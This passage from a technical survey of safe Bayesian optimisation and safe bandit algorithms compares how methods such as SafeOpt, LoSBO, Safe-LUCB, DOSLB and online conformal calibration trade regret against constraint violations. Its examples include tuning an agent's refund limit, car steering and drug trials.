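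In tests on 15 simulated networks, with ten starting points in each, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven queries earlier than plain SafeOpt-MC. That would save about a week in a network with one measurement a day. For beamwidth, the two methods' results largely overlapped, with a small early advantage for CoSBO. With data deliberately copied from the least similar antenna, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC. An unsafe random search found good settings faster than either method.

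In one run, the copied data gave CoSBO three separate safe regions to explore at the start. Data from elsewhere can thus get around the limit on reachability by supplying a seed on the far side of an unsafe region. But the new antenna's safety then depends on how similar it is to the old one. The comparison also measured how quickly each method found good settings, not how often it left users without coverage. The researchers scaled each function using its true minimum and maximum, which they knew only because the networks were simulated. An operator would have to estimate both from past data before the first live test.

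## Does the safety guarantee hold when its assumptions are guessed?

SafeOpt and its successors avoid unsafe queries as long as every confidence interval contains the true value of $g$. Each interval is $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$, so safety depends on the multiplier $\beta_t$. The learner certifies unsafe options if $\beta_t$ is too small, and never gets beyond its seed set if it is too large. The theorems give a way to calculate a valid multiplier, but implementers nearly always used a different number.

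### The multiplier

The original SafeOpt theorem takes its multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues:

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

With an information gain of 1, $t = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is already about 8,000, so the interval extends at least 90 standard deviations each way. Suppose the model's prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the company wants to know $g$ at one refund limit to within 0.5. The company needs four queries of that limit if the multiplier is 3, but about 3,200 if it is 90. By then, the multiplier given by the formula would be over 600.

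In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe blame the formula's large numerical constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 formula is far better, giving $B + 3.2R$ for the same inputs, but it still contains the maximum information gain, which is awkward to calculate. Most implementers picked a constant instead. In their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that used 2, 3 and 4, and they know of no earlier version of SafeOpt that used a proven value.

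With a multiplier of 2, the interval for one option at one moment contains the true value about 95% of the time if the function is drawn at random from the GP, because the value is then normally distributed. That is not enough for SafeOpt, which needs intervals that hold for all options and rounds at once, and for a fixed function that may be much rougher than a typical draw.

A valid multiplier that a computer can easily evaluate does exist:

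$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{K}_t/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) gives a nearly identical formula, and this slightly better one follows from an older doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. The first term, $B$, accounts for the roughness of $g$, because $g$ could differ from the prediction by up to $B$ standard deviations even if all answers were exact. The second term accounts for the noise. Its determinant measures how much the learner could find out from its actual queries, and it replaces $\gamma_t$.

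Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, $R = \sqrt\lambda$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Ten queries of the same option give a determinant of 101 and a second term of about 3.3, while ten queries of unrelated options give $11^{10}$ and about 5.5. With $B = 1$, the multipliers are 4.3 and 6.5, not much above the usual guesses.

### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues used this formula in Real-β-SafeOpt, their version of SafeOpt, and compared it with the usual shortcut on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a known RKHS norm of 10. They gave the GP the correct kernel and set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that many options were unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function.

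| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, average over functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Formula, norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt made unsafe queries in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. With the valid multiplier and the true norm, it made none. When the researchers understated the norm as 2.5, it made unsafe queries in 1,338 runs on that function, although their $\delta$ of 0.01 allows only about 100 such runs.

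With the understated norm, violations occurred in an average of only 0.86% of runs across all 100 functions, within the 1% allowance. But the theorem's 1% limit applies separately to every function that meets its assumptions. A company has only one constraint function, so it doesn't benefit if the learner would have been safer on others.

The valid multiplier, which produced the zeros in the table, also kept the search from starting in 30% of the runs. It is probably still larger than necessary, since it led to no violations in a million runs across all functions, when $\delta$ would have allowed 10,000.

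Constant multipliers can still be useful. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such heuristics often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That may be enough if a violation costs only a failed experiment. If violations can injure someone, the company can't find the right constant by trial and error, because it would learn that a constant was too small only from a violation. (Online conformal calibration adjusts intervals during the run, but it too has to tolerate some violations.)

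### Why nobody knows the norm

The valid multiplier needs a number $B$ at least as large as the RKHS norm of $g$, which depends on the kernel as well as the constraint. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of $\sin(2\pi x)$ on $[-1, 1]$ for three kernels from the popular Matérn family. The norm is 4.5 for the roughest kernel, 21.2 for the next and 64.7 for the smoothest, even though the function is the same each time, with a steepest slope of about 6.3.

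Measurements alone can show that a guessed bound on the norm of $g$ was too low, but not that it was high enough. If the measurements are noise-free, the norm of $g$ must be at least as large as the smallest norm of any function that passes exactly through them. However, no finite set of measurements gives an upper limit, because $g$ could have a narrow spike between the tested inputs.

For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that gives more weight to rapid oscillations. But Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. An engineer may know that a car responds smoothly to its steering settings but not whether the norm is 5 or 50.

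A very large guess can stall the learner, because $B$ enters the multiplier directly. If the noise variance is 0.1 and $B = 20$, the learner needs about 40 queries of the same option to bring the first term's contribution below 1 on each side. If the seed option is only 1 above the threshold, the learner can't certify anything new until then. In the experiment, setting $B$ to twice the true norm instead of the true norm raised the share of runs that never got started from 30% to 68%.

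The kernel's settings are another guess. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, so that the GP generalised too far from each measurement, around one run in ten had a violation. Many learners re-estimate such settings during a run, using data collected under the earlier settings.

### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm by taking safety decisions away from the GP. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a number $E$ that the noise never exceeds in either direction. After an answer $y$ at option $x$, it certifies every option $x'$ for which

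$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The proof is SafeOpt's safety proof with $y - E$ in place of the lower bound $\ell_t(x)$. This works because the noise is at most $E$, so $g(x) \ge y - E$.

If $L = 2$, $E = 0.05$, $h = 0$ and the company gets an answer of 0.65 at a refund limit of 0.30, LoSBO certifies every limit up to 0.60. This guarantee holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are right, so it has no $\delta$. LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which certified limit to query next, but a bad kernel or multiplier can only waste queries.

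In the same tests, with 20 queries per run, LoSBO had no violations and failed to get started in 0.018% of runs. On average, the value of its recommended option was 90.9% of the way from the threshold to the function's maximum, compared with 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm. However, the researchers set $L$ by calculating the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10%, so the tests don't show how well LoSBO works when $L$ is a bad guess.

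LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the certified set will grow to cover the reachable set. That guarantee relies on repeated queries to narrow an expander's interval, but LoSBO doesn't use GP intervals to certify safety. It considers each answer separately and subtracts the full $E$ from it, however many earlier answers agree. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they didn't encounter any in their experiments.

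Yes/no labels are an extreme case of this problem. If $g$ is the probability that a labeler approves an option and $h = 1/2$, each answer $y$ is 0 or 1, and the noise can be almost as large as 1. Even after a yes, $y - E$ is then close to zero, which is below $h$, so LoSBO can never certify a new option from single labels. Averaging many labels into one answer would not reduce the strict bound on the noise, so the company would again have to accept a small failure probability.

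LoSBO's assumptions suit machines better. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid swinging too sharply after a simulated disturbance. Tuning one controller parameter took 15 iterations and improved performance by 70%. Tuning three parameters then took 13 iterations and improved it by about 28%. The car never violated a constraint in either experiment.

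Twenty-eight safe tests are weak evidence about rare failures, because even if the tests were independent, a violation rate of up to about 10% would be consistent with them at 95% confidence. In the simulations, SafeOpt-MC had no violations either, so those runs are not evidence that the new safety rule made a difference. During the drives, communication faults also gave the optimiser some false measurements. The method still worked, but the proof does not hold if such an error exceeds $E$.

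### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that LoSBO replaces one unknown number, the norm, with two, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise limit. They consider $L$ about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair if the estimate has to come from data, because the steepest slope seen so far is only a lower limit on $L$. To find steeper slopes, the learner would need more queries, and it can't choose them safely without already knowing $L$.

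Fiedler and colleagues reply that $L$ needn't come from the learner's own data. It has a physical meaning because it bounds how fast the outcome changes, so engineers may be able to derive it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The company could reason similarly about refunds. If $g$ is minus the expected loss per order, as a share of the order's value, and the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same, raising the refund limit by one percentage point can't add more than one percentage point to the loss.

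The reply is only as good as the available knowledge. Menn and colleagues limited how sharply the car swings using $L = 3$ in simulation but 1.5 on the real car, based on expert knowledge and the simulation results. With the smaller value, LoSBO can certify options twice as far away. Experts can at least debate whether 1.5 is plausible for a car, but they would have little basis for judging an RKHS norm of 1.5.

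Lipschitz constants also fail for constraints that jump, because no finite $L$ is correct. If the agent's behaviour changes abruptly when a setting passes a certain value, the method may use one answer from just before the jump to certify unsafe options beyond it.

### Estimating the norm from simulated functions

Tokmak and co-authors kept the norm but tried to learn it during the search. Their 2025 algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise. It builds each function from randomly placed copies of the kernel, so it can calculate the norms exactly. With the settings in the experiments, it drops the largest norms, just under 80 of them, and takes the next largest as $B$. If a neural network's estimate of the norm is larger, the algorithm uses that instead, but the proof doesn't rely on the network.

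The theorem has two levels of probability because the simulated functions are random. With 99% confidence in the simulated draws, $B$ is large enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with the usual 1% allowance for noise, this makes all queries safe with probability at least 89%. That is a modest guarantee for experiments on a patient or an expensive robot, but a stricter setting would require a larger $B$, which would slow exploration.

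The critical assumption is that the norm of the true constraint is drawn at random from the same distribution as the simulated norms. The programmer sets that distribution by choosing how many copies of the kernel each simulated function contains and how large their coefficients may be, but the true constraint doesn't depend on those choices. If its norm is 50 and the simulated norms never exceed 10, a bound computed from a million simulated functions would be false despite its high stated confidence.

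Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to having access to nature's own probability distribution, and that in practice their simulated functions impose a prior on $g$. They add that a guessed norm also restricts which functions are possible, and that their bound at least adapts to data. That is a real advantage, but the guarantee has a different meaning. The original theorem covers every function with a norm of at most $B$, while theirs allows frequent failures on some functions if those functions are rare enough under the prior. In the table above, a norm of 2.5 would have met an average failure allowance of 1% despite the 13.38% on the worst function.

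*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) assumed that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The 2025 version replaced that assumption, gave tighter bounds and added a proof of safety for the whole algorithm. Both versions also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the tested options. The constraint is often roughest in unsafe regions, which the learner should never enter, so using a single norm for the whole space can make the learner needlessly cautious.

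When the researchers tested the 2025 estimator on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, it underestimated only two norms, well within the 10% allowance. But they had built the test functions from the same kernel and in a similar way to the simulated ones, so the result is weak evidence about constraints that arise in other ways. They also compared the new algorithm with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe queries with a guess of 1 and failed to find the optimum with a guess of 25, while the new algorithm made no unsafe queries and found the optimum. The new algorithm also tuned two settings of the motor controller that keeps a real pendulum upright, in 30 iterations and without an unsafe experiment.

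Wenzel and colleagues reject the random-function approach for many control problems because the real system is fixed but unknown. Their 2026 method measures the function on increasingly fine grids. For certain kernels, the norm of the fitted function approaches the true norm at a predictable rate, so they can extrapolate to it. In one-dimensional tests, the version designed to give an upper bound was within about 0.5% of the true norm, though in one case it fell very slightly below it.

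However, the method needs noise-free answers and must be able to test any point. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, so ten dimensions are infeasible. It's useful for replacing a slow but known controller with a fast approximation, where every query is just a calculation. In live testing, the learner would have to establish which options are safe before it could take the measurements that determine the norm.

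### Sampling the noise

The usual multiplier also requires large errors to be very rare and the noise limit $R$ to be the same everywhere. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution. The noise may differ between options and may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

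At each iteration, the algorithm draws a batch of simulated noise values and uses the largest absolute value as its limit on the real noise. With one unknown function and the settings in the paper, the batch contains 71 values at the first iteration and 171 at the 200th. The multiplier is still $B$ plus a noise term, which now combines the limits from all iterations so far. The method removes the restrictions on the noise but still requires a known RKHS norm, which was 1 in all the experiments.

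According to the theorem, there is a 90% probability that every query is safe, with 99.9% confidence in the simulated draws. But the proof limits the chance of excessive noise separately for each query. If that chance is as high as 10%, the noise will probably exceed its limit at least once in 200 queries. A single excess needn't invalidate an interval, because the other noise limits are usually loose enough to compensate, but the proof doesn't establish how often they are.

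The guarantee that the search will end is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the noise limits stay about the same size, the multiplier $\beta_t$ grows roughly like $\sqrt t$. SafeOpt's query bound requires $t/(\beta_t^2\gamma_t)$ to reach a certain value, but $\beta_t^2$ then grows roughly like $t$ and cancels the growth in the numerator. Tokmak and colleagues don't establish in general how fast the multiplier grows.

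With ordinary noise, the algorithm performed about as well as standard methods. With heavy-tailed noise that increased with the input, it stayed safe while the standard method made an unsafe query. But that comparison favored the algorithm, because the standard method assumed a noise size of $R = 0.00001$ when the actual noise at an input of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1. No value of $R$ is valid for such heavy tails, but a realistic one would have made the standard method much more cautious. The algorithm also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation.

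### Sampling whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, need neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. They treat the constraint as a sum of functions with random weights, where the user chooses the functions and the distribution of the weights. Step functions, for example, allow constraints that jump, which neither LoSBO nor a smooth kernel can represent.

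After each answer, the learner draws many random functions and adjusts each one to fit the data, allowing for simulated noise. The highest and lowest values of these functions at each option form a band. The learner certifies an option as safe if the lower edge of the band is at least $h$. For example, if three sampled functions take the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at an option, the band there runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the learner certifies the option if $h = 0$.

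Three functions are far too few for a guarantee. In an example with 1,000 grid points, the researchers wanted 99.9% confidence that the band contains the whole unknown function with probability at least 90%. The standard theorem required 21,338 sampled functions, because it allows for the possibility that a different function sets each of the band's 2,000 edge values. In practice, only a few functions touch the edges. A newer theorem lets the computer count them after sampling, which reduced the number of functions needed to 674, 28 of which determined the band. The computer drew 1,877 in total before it met the criterion. Drawing these functions requires no real queries, and using fewer of them also made the band narrower over most of the range.

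The guarantee covers one iteration at a time. With the experiments' settings, each query is safe with probability at least 90%, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the chance of a violation in a run of 20 queries. To guarantee by adding up the risks that the whole run is safe with 95% probability, the learner would have to lower the allowed risk per query from 10% to 0.25%. That would require roughly 40 times as many sampled functions and widen the band.

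The method also assumes that the true constraint has the same distribution as the sampled functions, both before and after the data are observed. It adjusts the samples to fit the data in a convenient way, but the result generally isn't the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Even a user who chose exactly the right building blocks and weights could therefore get a band with the wrong coverage. Tokmak and colleagues call the adjusted distribution a modelling assumption and leave the effects of getting it wrong to future work.

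In an experiment on a motor-driven pendulum, the method used a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.01 for the building blocks and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The controller improved considerably in 20 iterations, and no test was unsafe. But if each test independently had a 10% chance of being unsafe, all 20 would still be safe about 12% of the time.

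## What does a limit on violations cost in a bandit or linear model?

SafeOpt and its relatives search for a good option and then stop, so their theorems count queries. An agent that learns while serving customers has no such end point. Every order it handles is both a query and an action, and the company loses money on each poor choice, however safe. Bandit theory measures this loss by regret. If $f(x)$ is the reward, $x^*$ the best safe option and $x_t$ the choice in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

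$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\big).$$

A learner that earns 0.1 less than the best safe option on every order has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 orders. If regret instead grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ orders, the average loss per order shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, it is 0.01 after 10,000 orders and 0.001 after a million.

The regret a safety requirement adds depends on how strict it is. The strictest rule requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no round has a violation. A looser rule limits the running total of shortfalls below the threshold. The loosest limits only the share of rounds with a violation.

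### No violation in any round

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, studied the strictest rule in a linear model. The options form a continuous region. The reward and the constraint depend on the same unknown weights, so the learner sees only rewards and works out safety from them. It knows that the option zero is safe with room to spare. Since the weights also have a known maximum length, every option close enough to zero must be safe too. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

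1. For $T'$ rounds it picks random options from the small region around zero. These cover every direction, so the error in the estimated weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T'}$ in all of them.
2. In each later round it certifies the options that are safe under all weights consistent with the data, and picks the certified option with the highest upper bound on its reward.

The second phase is the usual optimistic method for bandits, restricted to certified options. Optimism normally works because the option that looks best either is good or turns out worse than it looked, which corrects the estimate. But this argument requires $x^*$ to be among the certified options. If it isn't, the learner can keep losing reward even when its estimates for the certified options are correct.

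Whether exploration solves this problem depends on the slack at the optimum, $g(x^*) - h$. The learner can certify $x^*$ once its error in $g$ is smaller than the slack, which takes on the order of $1/\text{slack}^2$ exploratory rounds. If it knows the slack, it can explore for that long, and its regret then grows like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, as it would without a constraint. But with two features, noise of size 0.1, a million rounds and a starting region half as wide as the full one, the formula gives about 16,000 exploratory rounds for a slack of 0.1 and 1.6 million for a slack of 0.01, which is more than the whole run.

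With zero slack, no amount of exploration is enough to certify $x^*$. After $T'$ rounds of exploration, the certified set still falls short of $x^*$ by about $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and the learner loses roughly that much reward in every later round. Its total loss is about $T' + T/\sqrt{T'}$, which is smallest when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, so the regret also grows like $T^{2/3}$. The same bound applies if the learner doesn't know the slack. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Zero slack is probably common, since the best option often lies on the boundary, as with refund limits.

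### Dropping the exploration phase

In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) obtained regret of order $\sqrt T$ even with zero slack. Their problem is slightly different, because the constraint has its own weights and the learner gets a noisy measurement of $g$ in every round. In each round, their Thompson sampling algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws random reward weights around its current estimate and picks the certified option that would be best under those weights.

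The proof relies on the options on the straight line between zero and $x^*$. If the interval at $x^*$ extends $w$ on each side of the estimate, and zero is safe by a margin $m$, the learner has certified as safe every option up to at least a fraction $1/(1+2w/m)$ of the way to $x^*$. With $m = 0.5$, that fraction is 71% when $w = 0.1$ and 96% when $w = 0.01$. The learner therefore loses reward only in proportion to its uncertainty in the direction of $x^*$. Safe-LUCB's proof instead uses the error in the worst direction at the end of the exploration phase.

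Safe-LTS draws its random weights from a wider distribution than ordinary Thompson sampling does, to make up for the missing part of the line. If options and weights both have length at most 1, the draws are five times as wide for a margin of 0.5 and 21 times as wide for a margin of 0.1. With this extra width, a draw makes some certified option look as good as $x^*$ often enough to give a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. Thompson sampling without a constraint has the same rate.

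Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, returned to deterministic optimism and improved the dependence on the number of features. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, widens the reward intervals but not the safety intervals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the known safe option $x_0$ has reward $r_0$. The regret bound is then of order

$$\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{g(x_0)-h}\right) d\sqrt T.$$

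The denominator is the seed option's margin, not the slack at the optimum. For a seed with a reward of 0.5, the factor is 2 if the margin is 0.5 and 51 if it is 0.01. A company that starts from a very cautious policy can therefore learn faster than one that starts close to the limit, unless the cautious policy earns almost nothing.

Part of this cost is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, any safe algorithm has a regret of at least

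$$\max\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21\,(g(x_0)-h)^2}\right)$$

on some problem. With five features, 250,000 rounds, $r_0 = 0.5$ and a margin of 0.01, the first term is about 42 and the second about 238. If the margin is as small as $1/\sqrt T$, regret has to grow in proportion to $T$, so the learner never closes the difference from $x^*$. It remains open whether the squared margin in this bound is the best possible.

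*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) had already improved on earlier regret bounds in two special cases, where the best option is clearly separated from the others or where the option set consists of finitely many line segments that meet at one point.

All of these methods need a path of related options from the seed towards the optimum. If the options are unrelated, testing the seed gives no information about the others, so no learner can try a second option and be sure it is safe. For the same reason, learners restricted to certified arms got stuck on most of the problems in ACOL's comparison. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that $g$ average at least $h$ over the learner's random choice. If the seed is safe by 0.1 and an untested option might be unsafe by 0.9, the learner may pick the untested option 10% of the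 time. That may be acceptable when the constraint is a budget, but one order in ten could be a serious violation.

### SGP-UCB

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the two phases of Safe-LUCB to Gaussian processes. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, queries random options from the seed set for $T'$ rounds. It then certifies every option with $\ell_t(x) \ge h$ and picks the certified option with the highest upper bound on reward.

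The analysis avoids zero slack by measuring regret against the best option with $g(x) \ge h + \varepsilon$, which has a slack of at least $\varepsilon$. The exploration phase then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the regret after it grows like $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. This regret doesn't include any extra reward available only at options with $g(x)$ between $h$ and $h+\varepsilon$.

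Unlike SafeOpt, SGP-UCB is guaranteed to compete with the best option anywhere, even in a separate safe region. This guarantee relies on a seed set rich enough to determine the constraint everywhere under the model. For a linear constraint in $d$ dimensions, $d$ suitably varied options are enough. For the squared-exponential kernel, the analysis needs on the order of $(d + \log(T/\varepsilon))^d$ options. In the paper's experiments, with $d = 2$, $T = 500$ rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that expression is about 164, which is more than the 100 options available.

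The exploration formula is no more practical. It gives more than 70,000 rounds for the same experiments, so the researchers instead stopped exploring once the certified set had not changed for 20 rounds, or after at most 100 rounds. SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC with a large seed set, but did poorly with a small one. A version with no exploration phase had almost linear regret in every test, so the experiments support exploring first, but they don't support the number of rounds the theorem gives.

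### A limit on the total violation

Some safety limits have a margin built in, so that going slightly over does little harm. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, argue that this is true of many limits on drug side effects and engineering loads. In their model, several linear constraints define an unknown polytope, a region with flat sides. Their algorithm, DOSLB, needs no seed set and is optimistic about safety as well as reward. It allows any option that is safe under at least one set of weights consistent with the data, and picks the allowed option with the highest possible reward. With a single constraint, DOSLB requires $u_t(x) \ge h$, whereas Safe-LUCB requires $\ell_t(x) \ge h$.

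The total violation can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the interval at $x_t$ is valid and $u_t(x_t) \ge h$, then

$$h - g(x_t) \;\le\; u_t(x_t) - \ell_t(x_t),$$

so no violation can be larger than the width of the interval. A large violation is possible only where the learner is very uncertain, and the resulting measurement reduces that uncertainty. If the width for one option is $1/\sqrt n$ at its $n$th query, the widths over 10,000 queries add up to less than 200. With $K$ unrelated options, the sum grows like $\sqrt{KT}$. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a bound of this order, apart from logarithms, on the total violation of any of several constraints. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) also adds up interval widths to bound both regret and violations.

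The strength of a limit on total violation depends on how the theorem calculates the total. A net total lets safe rounds cancel unsafe ones, whereas a positive total adds up only the shortfalls, $\max(0, h - g(x_t))$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both and notes that, under the positive total, a learner cannot make up for early violations with very safe choices later. A learner that alternates between 0.5 above the threshold and 0.5 below it has a net total of zero after 10,000 rounds, but a positive total of 2,500. A net total could therefore suit a limit on spending, but not one on injuries. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) guarantees zero violation after a certain time, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is a net total.

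Even with the looser rule, some regret or violation is inevitable. Suppose the reward is the refund limit itself and the cut-off is either 0.49 or 0.51. If $g$ falls by 0.01 for each 0.01 of $x$ and the noise has size 1, the learner needs on the order of $1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$ rounds to find out which cut-off is correct. Until then, any limit up to 0.50 loses at least 0.01 per round if the cut-off is 0.51, and any higher limit violates the constraint by more than 0.01 per round if the cut-off is 0.49. Over 2,500 rounds this adds up to about 25 units of regret or violation. Halving the distance between the cut-offs would quadruple the number of rounds and halve the loss per round, so the total would double.

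Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which either the regret or the positive violation total is at least of order $\sqrt T$, even if all other candidates are far worse than the best option. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) proves the same rate for the sum of regret and violations in a related problem. A learner that never violates the constraint therefore has regret of at least order $\sqrt T$ on some problems.

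Nearly all of DOSLB's loss comes from violations. Under a mild technical condition, its regret grows only like $\log^2 T$, while its violation total grows like $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. If the company ignores violations smaller than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total from larger violations grows only like $\log^2 T$, because the intervals soon become narrower than the tolerance. If the learner chooses from a finite list, the regret and the full violation total both grow like $\log^2 T$, because it doesn't have to locate a point on a continuous boundary.

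Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS on a problem with two features and one unknown constraint, in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. Safe-LTS had essentially no violations but an average regret of over 7,000. The best safe option gave a reward of 2 per round, and Safe-LTS averaged less than 65% of that. DOSLB had almost no regret and total violations of about 800, or 0.08 per round. Its total violations beyond a tolerance of 0.05 had almost stopped growing by round 5,000. Moradipari and colleagues had found that Safe-LTS performed much closer to a learner that knew the safe set, but they tested it on different problems with less noise.

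A small violation total can consist of many small violations. The proof shows that when DOSLB aims at the correct corner of the safe region, its reward is at least that of the best safe option, which usually means it slightly exceeds the limit. In most runs of the experiment, it aimed at a wrong corner in fewer than 1% of rounds, so it probably violated the constraint slightly in most rounds. The published implementation is slow when there are many constraints. With $d$ features and $U$ unknown constraints, it solves $(2d)^{U+1}$ optimisation problems per round, which is 64 million for ten features and five unknown constraints.

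The constraint may also change during the run. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) adds an exploration phase to handle this. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, one recommended setting makes this phase about 1,000 rounds long. A longer phase reduces the effect of the changes on regret but does not improve the bound on violations.

### A limit on the violation rate

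The bounds so far all assume valid confidence intervals. Online conformal calibration replaces that assumption with feedback, widening the next intervals after each violation. Zhang, Park and Simeone introduced it to safe optimisation in 2024 with SAFE-BOCP, a variant of SafeOpt. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) set out its update rule and build on it in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*.

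The learner keeps a running score $e_t$ of its excess violations. After each query it computes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha'), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+e_{t+1}}{2}\right),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\alpha'$ is slightly below the permitted rate $\alpha$. The second formula treats scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. A score of 0.9 gives the multiplier $\beta = 1.64$. At a score of 1 the multiplier is infinite, and the learner can use only the options it knew to be safe at the start.

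Suppose the company allows violations in 5% of 1,000 rounds and sets $\eta = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0$. The formula then gives an $\alpha'$ of about 3.9%. Each violation raises the score by 0.096 and each safe round lowers it by 0.0039, so it takes about 25 safe rounds to cancel one violation. If the score is 0.9, one violation raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.88. A second violation immediately afterwards confines the learner to its seed set for the next 24 rounds.

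This guarantees at most 50 violations for any constraint, however inaccurate the GP is. A violation can occur only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds $1 + \eta$. This bound also limits the number of violations, because the score equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the number of violations beyond the target. The proof requires no kernel, RKHS norm or Lipschitz constant, but the fallback must be safe and the learner must observe whether each query was a violation. Zhang and colleagues also treat noisy observations, but they assume a known amount of noise.

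A bad model mostly wastes queries, but it can also determine when the violations happen. The score starts at 0 and the intervals have no width, so the learner accepts anything whose predicted value is above the threshold. In the example, the first 11 rounds could all be violations before the learner has to fall back on its seed set. A long safe period has the same effect because it lowers the score again. The guarantee also doesn't account for severity, so a refund one cent over the limit counts the same as one that empties the account. If the first serious violation ends the trial, a guarantee about the remaining 999 rounds is of no use.

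Avery and colleagues apply the method to constraints that compare a new option with an existing policy. For instance, a new drug may have to lower blood pressure almost as much as the standard one would have. Nobody observes what the standard drug would have done for the same patient, so the learner estimates it from past data. It trains a predictor on part of the data and uses the predictor's errors on the rest to compute an upper bound that the missing outcome exceeds with probability at most, say, 1%. To keep the total violation rate at 5%, the learner has to aim for $(0.05 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01)$, or about 4%. If the constraint contains four such estimates, the target drops to about 1%.

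This extension again requires a statistical assumption, that past patients are interchangeable with new ones after reweighting. This could fail if the trial hospital serves an older population and the weights don't account for that correctly. The theorem also gives a probability of safety for each query, but the online calibration it relies on controls only the violation rate over the whole run. In tests on a chemical-reaction simulator and the MovieLens ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate, and most of the violations the learner counted were not real. With a strict tolerance, however, the learner was cautious and often went back to the standard policy. Avery and colleagues say that controlling the violation rate is not sufficient for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

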